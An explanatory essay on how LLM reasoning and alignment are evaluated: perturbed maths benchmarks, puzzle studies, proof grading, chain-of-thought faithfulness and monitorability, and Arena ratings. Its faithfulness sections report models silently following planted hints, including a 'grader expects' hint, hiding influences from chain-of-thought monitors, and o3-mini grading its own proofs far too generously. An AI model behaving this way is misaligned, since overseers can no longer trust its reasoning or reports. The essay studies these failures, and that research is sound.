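A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it can only guess a birthday it has never seen or decline to answer. Evaluators usually test this ability to work out answers by marking only the final answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic* as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They stress novelty because a model that has memorized a solution can reproduce every step without reasoning.

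A test that marks only the final answer can't show whether a model recalled it, followed instructions or reasoned. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and the model has to find the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. If its training data contained the problem, it can recall "190". If the prompt tells it to double 44 and then add 44 and 58, it only has to follow instructions. It reasons if it works out for itself that it needs Sunday's number before it can find the total. Knowledge plays a part every time, since a model that hasn't learned what "twice" means will fail however well it plans.

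### Changing the question

To separate reasoning from recall, an evaluator can alter a question without changing the method needed to solve it, and check whether accuracy holds. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Renaming Oliver doesn't affect the answer, but changing 44 to 37 makes it 37 + 58 + 74 = 169, so a model that repeats a memorized "190" will be wrong. The evaluator can also add an irrelevant clause. In one version by Mirzadeh and colleagues, five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". That doesn't affect the total, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

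Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions from each template. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill, and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models they tested.

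| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. Their results from changing the names and numbers in questions are weak evidence for this. Gemma 2 9B's score varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of 100 questions, which they took as a sign of fragility because the reasoning steps were the same in each set. But a model with a steady 79% chance of getting each question right could vary by about 18 points through luck alone. The variation does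 show that the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong.

The average drops are also uncertain, because 100 original questions give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues found nearly all the drops statistically significant when they treated the original score as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under a different test, which also allows for error in the original score.

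Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the openly available models and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of these cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of four alternative prompt formats, two of which asked for computer code. These results leave little support for a general claim about reasoning, although there were too few questions to rule out a small drop in accuracy.

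Długosz and colleagues didn't examine the problems with irrelevant clauses, where accuracy fell by far too much to be due to chance. GPT-4o's, for example, fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. One explanation other than weak reasoning is that school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so models may treat every number as relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether examples would correct this by showing models eight solved problems in which the correct solution didn't use such a clause. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse, which counts against this explanation, at least for small models.

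### Newer models on altered questions

Stronger models seem to cope better with distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 questions, and the only model whose performance collapsed when distracting text was added was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. The weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues found therefore looks more like a fault of particular models than a limit on all of them.

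According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors still lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points across several tasks with its reasoning mode on, and the drop was largest on GSM8K. GPT-5.4 had the largest average drop among the leading systems compared, so extra reasoning didn't compensate for the errors. However, a typo can remove information needed to solve a problem, so this tests reasoning less directly than changing a name does.

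*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates variants by rewriting questions while keeping the final answer the same, so nobody has to work out new answers. But a model that recognizes the original question can still get the variant right by recalling the original answer.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that the accuracy of models built specifically to reason fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain level of difficulty. The researchers used puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty precisely and have a program check every move.

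The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

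Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle didn't help.

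In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment's design had caused the apparent collapse. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for failing to solve such puzzles. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, but Lawsen ran too few trials to draw a firm conclusion.

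The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs in a revised version of their paper. The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so the solution for eight disks needs roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves.

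A steady error rate per move can produce a collapse on a graph without any sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 8%, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. But a steady error rate can't fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, so its error rate per move must have been far lower there than that of a model that goes wrong after 40 moves with eight disks.

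In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

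In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This is easier than its length suggests, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the pattern repeats. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

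The puzzle results support a narrower conclusion, that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures by hand, even with enough room to write. This matters to anyone who wants a model to process a thousand records without software. The results don't show a fundamental barrier to reasoning, and they are limited evidence about models released since. The programs that models wrote for Lawsen don't establish that the models can reason through the puzzles either, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have recalled the code.

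### BrainBench and everyday traps

People can solve the Tower of Hanoi but find it tedious. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) instead uses questions that people should find trivial. One is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car. Many models recommend walking because that is usually sensible for a short distance, but the car has to get there too.

The benchmark has 100 questions in 20 categories, each based on a different trap. Tang reports accuracy over repeated runs and the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results table lists 300 answers per model, or three per question, and the category scores also fit three. The share answered correctly every time is therefore probably based on three runs, and would be lower if it were based on ten.

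| Model | Accuracy | Correct in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |

Haiku was more accurate than either version of GPT-5.4 but less consistent than both. Someone who asks a question once cares about accuracy, but a company that automates the same decision thousands of times needs the model to be right every time.

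GPT-4o got 0% on questions like the one about the rental car. Guessing between walking and driving would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o was systematically following the wrong rule. Extended thinking added only about three points to the overall accuracy of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and lowered their scores in some categories. But with five questions in a category, a change of 20 points may mean that only three answers out of 15 were different.

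Tang did not give the test to people, so the claim that anyone would find it trivial is an assumption. Some of the expected answers are open to dispute. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The expected answer is "sail", but a boat that needs repair might not float. All eight models got three of the questions wrong every time, which could mean that they share a weakness or that those questions are faulty.

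### The hardest tests in late 2026

Scores on much harder problems have risen quickly. The best reasoning models of early 2025 scored only around 3% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's new model on Tier 4, the hardest part of that test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the figure at 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, or about 42 correct answers. The test can no longer distinguish Astra from a better model.

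ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because the model played with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each new position, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember.

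The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
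|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from better access to earlier moves. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 versus $26,098 for the best standard run.

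Comparisons between models are misleading unless the harness is the same. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% was widely published, including by TNW, alongside 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. Sol had also done much better with more memory. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were preserving reasoning and condensing conversations.

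Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, has since claimed a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, compared with the model's 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's test of its own product and deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results, but if it is correct, a harness can hide most of the difference between two models.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

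Each of Astra's scores measures the model together with a harness. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse, but few people would conclude that her reasoning had got worse. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory but no solutions, so it is reasonable to credit Astra with working out the games.

It is harder to credit a result to the model alone when the harness lets it run programs. In another experiment by ARC Prize, Astra wrote its own software for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended to deal with guards and patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human players had no such help. The same issue arose with the Tower of Hanoi, where Shojaee and colleagues banned tools to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

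The Standard harness score is better for comparing models because every model gets the same interface. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, though the model may not do as well in other software. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence.

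### What a failed variant proves

Failing an altered question shows that a model cannot reason only if something able to reason would have succeeded and nothing else caused the failure. In the cases above, other possible causes included larger numbers, too little memory and puzzles with no solution. People who reason well also make mistakes in long calculations.

A genuine failure usually supports a narrower claim than that the model cannot reason. Adding an irrelevant clause to questions cut o1-preview's accuracy by about 15 points, so it sometimes failed to ignore information that didn't matter. But it scored 94.0% when questions had two extra conditions, slightly above its score without them, which would be hard to explain if it had only been matching questions to familiar solutions. A stronger case against a model's reasoning would need failures that persist under different prompts, with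 enough memory, on questions that people have been shown to answer correctly.

Knowing about a large drop in accuracy is useful to a buyer, whatever its cause. If a model gets 87% on published questions and 22% on the same questions with an irrelevant clause added, the published score is a poor guide to how it will handle untidy questions from customers.

### What a right answer proves

A correct answer to a hard problem is stronger evidence of sound reasoning when unsound reasoning is less likely to reach it. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which always succeeds. On a test with four options, the unsound attempts would guess correctly about a quarter of the time, so about 80% of the right answers would come from sound reasoning (0.5 / 0.625). If the answer is instead a number that unsound attempts reach only 1% of the time, the share rises to 99%.

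Difficult problems with unusual numerical answers are therefore much better evidence than multiple-choice quizzes. But a model can still reach the right answer by unsound means other than guessing. It may have seen a similar problem, or it may work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and assume that it always holds. That pattern is only a conjecture, but the model would get full marks if the number were right. Mistakes can also cancel out. A model that wrongly subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis and then added five too many would still answer 190.

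Success on one kind of problem is also limited evidence of success on another. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly in five BrainBench categories, including one on exponential growth, but only 40% in the category on what someone can see from a given position. An average over both kinds of question would poorly reflect its accuracy on either.

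## Reasoning judged by the steps shown

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some of the lucky or copied answers that a final-answer score counts as right. A right answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has step validity, faithfulness or readability. Step validity means that each written step follows from what comes before it. Faithfulness here means that the text reflects what actually led to the answer, not that it agrees with a source text. Readability means that whoever checks the text can follow it.

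Suppose a coat costs $80 before a 25% discount, and the prompt includes a note giving the discounted price as $60. Three models all correctly answer $60, but each model's reasoning has only one of the three properties.

| How the model reached $60 | What it wrote | Valid | Faithful | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the note | A correct calculation, in shorthand that nobody else can follow | Yes | No | No |
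| Subtracted $25 instead of 25%, then rounded $55 up to $60 | Exactly that, in the same shorthand | No | Yes | No |
| Copied the note | "25% of $80 is $25, and $80 minus $25 is $60" | No | No | Yes |

An expert who understands the text can check whether the reasoning is valid without knowing anything about the model. Checking whether the reasoning is faithful is harder because it requires evidence about how the model produced the answer.

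### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can check the validity of reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, written by 12 openly available models. Each solution is divided into steps, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest step containing an error. A model taking the test must find that step or report that there is no error.

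One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps of the solution correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, so the experts marked it as wrong. They didn't judge the later steps because it is unclear whether to call a step right or wrong when it follows validly from a false premise.

Zheng and colleagues had three experts examine each solution. If the three disagreed, they brought in one or two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed.

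Many solutions with the right final answer still contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for the school problems in GSM8K, and for the competition problems it was 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. The true shares may be higher, because experts agreed less readily on flawed solutions than on sound ones and so probably discarded more of the flawed ones. However, a missing justification also counted as an error, so some of these solutions were incomplete rather than false. The models that wrote them date from 2024 or earlier.

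ProcessBench scores a checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything scores 0. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9. Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. One, Math-Shepherd, scored only 31.5. It had learned to rate a step by how often that step led to a right final answer, which is a poor guide if right answers often follow wrong steps. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human judgments of each step reached 56.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concludes that labels for individual steps remain important for doing well on ProcessBench.

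### Grading whole proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for proofs, so a contestant who guesses the right number gets little credit. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 contest, four times each. Two graders with olympiad experience marked every solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42 across the six problems.

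Leading models already rivalled top human contestants in competitions that mark only numerical answers. On the proofs, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. None of the other seven scored above 2.0. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. All except Gemini came out after the contest, so their training data could have included solutions.

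Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed the pattern always held. They claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. A confident tone was therefore almost no evidence that a proof was valid.

In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for ending with a single answer in a box.

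Models improved quickly after that. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. The competition's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The USAMO results therefore describe only the models of early 2025.

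Grading is expensive because it still relies mainly on experts (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026). When Petrov and colleagues tried model graders, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, against 0.9 from people, even though it had a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare them with. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues present an automatic grader whose agreement with experts was 26.4% higher than the previous best grader's, on a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but it reduced the grading error by only 14%.

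A formal proof needs no human grader. The model writes in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. This establishes that the steps are valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the translation leaves out a condition, the program may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote olympiad proofs in Lean in 2024, after people had translated the problems by hand. Petrov and colleagues add that formal checking is harsh on mostly correct work, since it rejects a proof for a minor slip, and that it makes poor use of models' skill with ordinary language.

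### Planting a hint

Even a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it. To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they infer that the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

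Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023, before reasoning models became common. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted but their explanations never mentioned the cause. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

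Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and the models switched to it in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or about 29%. Disclosure of the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

Young measured disclosure in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a keyword search counted any mention of the hint, and three model graders decided the remaining cases. The table omits the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place and rarely changed an answer.

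| Hint | What the prompt added | Disclosed, by Claude's judgment | Disclosed, by keywords and three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
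| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest disclosure rate by one method and the highest by the other. The two methods differ in how they treat a response that mentions that a professor favours option B but then gives unrelated reasons for choosing B. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the rule for what counts as disclosure. The wording of the hints probably matters too. With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, and Young attributes part of the difference to more explicit hints.

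Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. This gap isn't good evidence for Young's suggestion that models suppress what they recognize, because a short answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it.

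Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, at relatively low rates.

### When a hint needs no mention

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objects to the Anthropic study in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The hint "The answer is B" takes no working out, so a model can use it within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, and has no need to write anything about it. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and expects it to be most informative when the model needs it.

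Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small Llama and Gemma models, which left the hint out at least 80% of the time. With a professor's hint, the Gemma model's chance of mentioning it at least once rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance rises with more attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in 13% of attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, but most users read only one attempt.

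Their other evidence is better. When reasoning omitted the hint, they replaced all of its text with three dots. For one Llama model given the professor's hint, this changed 20% to 40% of the answers, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. For the other two models, the share was generally below 20%.

METR made its hints harder to use. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count and add. The questions were hard maths problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each problem in all ten attempts without a hint, so a right answer almost certainly came from the hint. In 21,272 runs with hints that models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which that reasoning plausibly hid both the hint and the steps for working it out.

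That result depends on METR's lenient definition of faithfulness. If the hint is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then multiplies and adds them correctly, METR counts the text as faithful because it shows the calculation. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to say that it used the hint, models weren't reliably faithful even with complex hints. METR also used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the hints, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the hints more often.

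In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot reports a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing that they had, but rarely did so when the hints needed computation.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that models don't always disclose what influenced their answers, even on hard problems. They gave models difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis, and compared results with and without a fact about the patient. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. Then at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of its right answers with the fact depended on it. If the reasoning names the fact as an influence in only 2% of those answers, most of that influence is unreported.

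Bürger and colleagues then kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these right answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model can't have settled on the diagnosis first and invented the reasoning afterwards, because it needed the written reasoning to reach the diagnosis.

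These results are compatible with METR's. METR's models had to work out the hint in writing. A model making a diagnosis may need to convert laboratory values in writing, but it might take the patient's sex into account in a single forward pass. This difference can't explain every case, because Bürger and colleagues also found undisclosed influences that depended on the written reasoning. Such an influence may slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to appear in the text only if the model has to devote a long enough unbroken stretch of reasoning to it, but they haven't tested this. They also assume that any fact with a noticeable effect is important enough to mention, and some doctors might disagree.

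### Measuring how informative the reasoning is

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability instead of faithfulness in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a person or another model, can use the reasoning to detect a particular kind of behaviour.

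Emmons and colleagues measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored by scoring its legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the user needs to reach the same output. A model grader scores only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, because an easy problem may not need written reasoning and a wrong answer may come from confusion. To check the method, Emmons and colleagues encoded some texts and deleted parts of others, and the scores fell as expected. Five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

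Such high scores make it hard to rank models, but a developer could notice if a new training method lowered them. The scores don't show that the reasoning is faithful, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. A model that copied $60 from the note and then wrote out a correct calculation in plain English would get full marks on both scales.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores a monitor by multiplying the share of cases it correctly flags, among those with the behavior it looks for, by the share it correctly passes, among those without it. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. METR built a detector that read a model's reasoning without seeing the prompt and judged whether the model had used a hint. It flagged 99.3% of the runs with hints and passed 96.2% of the honest solutions, so by this measure it would score about 0.96.

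A detector with a good score can still raise many false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a hint, METR's detector would flag about 39 of the 1,000 runs, and 38 of those would be false alarms.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score, which divides how often the monitor identifies an influence by the minimum share of successes the influence must have caused. Bürger and colleagues use the same ratio and get 0.1 (2% divided by 20%), where the maximum is 1. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every fact in the prompt as an influence would do well.

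All these scores apply only to the model tested, so the evaluations need repeating when a new model replaces it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What to infer from a plausible explanation

If readers can check every step, the explanation doesn't need to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model remembered the result and worked backwards. Plausible steps still need checking, because half of the solutions with right answers to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench contained a flaw that only an expert's reading revealed.

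A model's explanation is limited evidence of why it gave its answer. If a suspicious influence appears in the text, that is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is less informative. Suppose a hint influences 20% of a model's answers and is disclosed in the reasoning for 25% of those, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the reasoning contains no mention of a hint, the chance that one influenced the answer falls only from 20% to about 16%. If the disclosure rate were 90%, it would fall to about 2%.

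*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it sampled treated chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may not reveal what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting thoughts into models' reasoning reliably changed their outputs, but the models' explanations seldom disclosed the inserted thoughts, and almost never did when those thoughts were extreme. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a diagnosis would learn more by running the same case several times with each sex in the record than by asking the model.

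## Alignment as approval, honesty and safe conduct

Alignment is the degree to which a model's conduct matches what its users, developers or society intend, and these groups may intend different things. Tests of alignment mostly record what a model does, because its explanation of itself is limited evidence. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many evaluators still group their tests by these aims.

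The aims can conflict within a single request. Suppose a landlord gives a chatbot a failed fire inspection report and asks for a letter telling tenants that the building passed. Writing the letter would please the landlord, but it would be dishonest and could get someone killed. A bare refusal is honest and harmless but doesn't help anyone. The best response is probably to offer a letter that gives the real result, though the landlord may like it less. A test that measures only his satisfaction would rank these responses differently from one that checks the letter against the report.

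| Kind of test | What the evaluator observes | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vote | Which of two answers a person chooses | False claims that the person can't spot |
| Honesty test | Whether a statement under pressure matches the model's answer without pressure | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Refusal test | Whether the model declines a listed request | Harm from requests that aren't on the list |
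| Behavioural audit | What the model does in a simulated situation | Different conduct outside the simulation |

### How votes become a rating

Data on approval are easier to collect in bulk than data on honesty or safe conduct. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

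A plain win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds of a win. On the customary scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth with 1,507. With a 20-point lead, Carbon should win about 53% of the votes between them that aren't ties. It should win about 55% against the fifteenth model, which had 1,493 points. Differences in rank at the top of the table therefore reflect small differences in approval. The differences in approval are larger further down, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should beat Carbon only about 22% of the time.

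Giving each model a single score also predicts results between models that have not been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails for closely related models. Results against other opponents implied that Llama 3 70B would win 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 cast.

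Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from choice theory. Two near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details, and the better one wins more consistently than its overall score suggests. A choice between two very different answers is more a matter of taste. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied, which would turn a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. The multiplier ranged from 1.19 to 1.43, depending on how they treated ties.

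Correcting for it barely changed the leaderboard's order. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Counting direct votes between the two would be a better test than subtracting their ratings.

### The dispute over private testing

The way Arena admits models can also affect their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, then published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

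The best of several scores tends to be too high, because luck affects each one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because luck often produces a gap of 17 points and a developer who published only the higher score would still gain four places.

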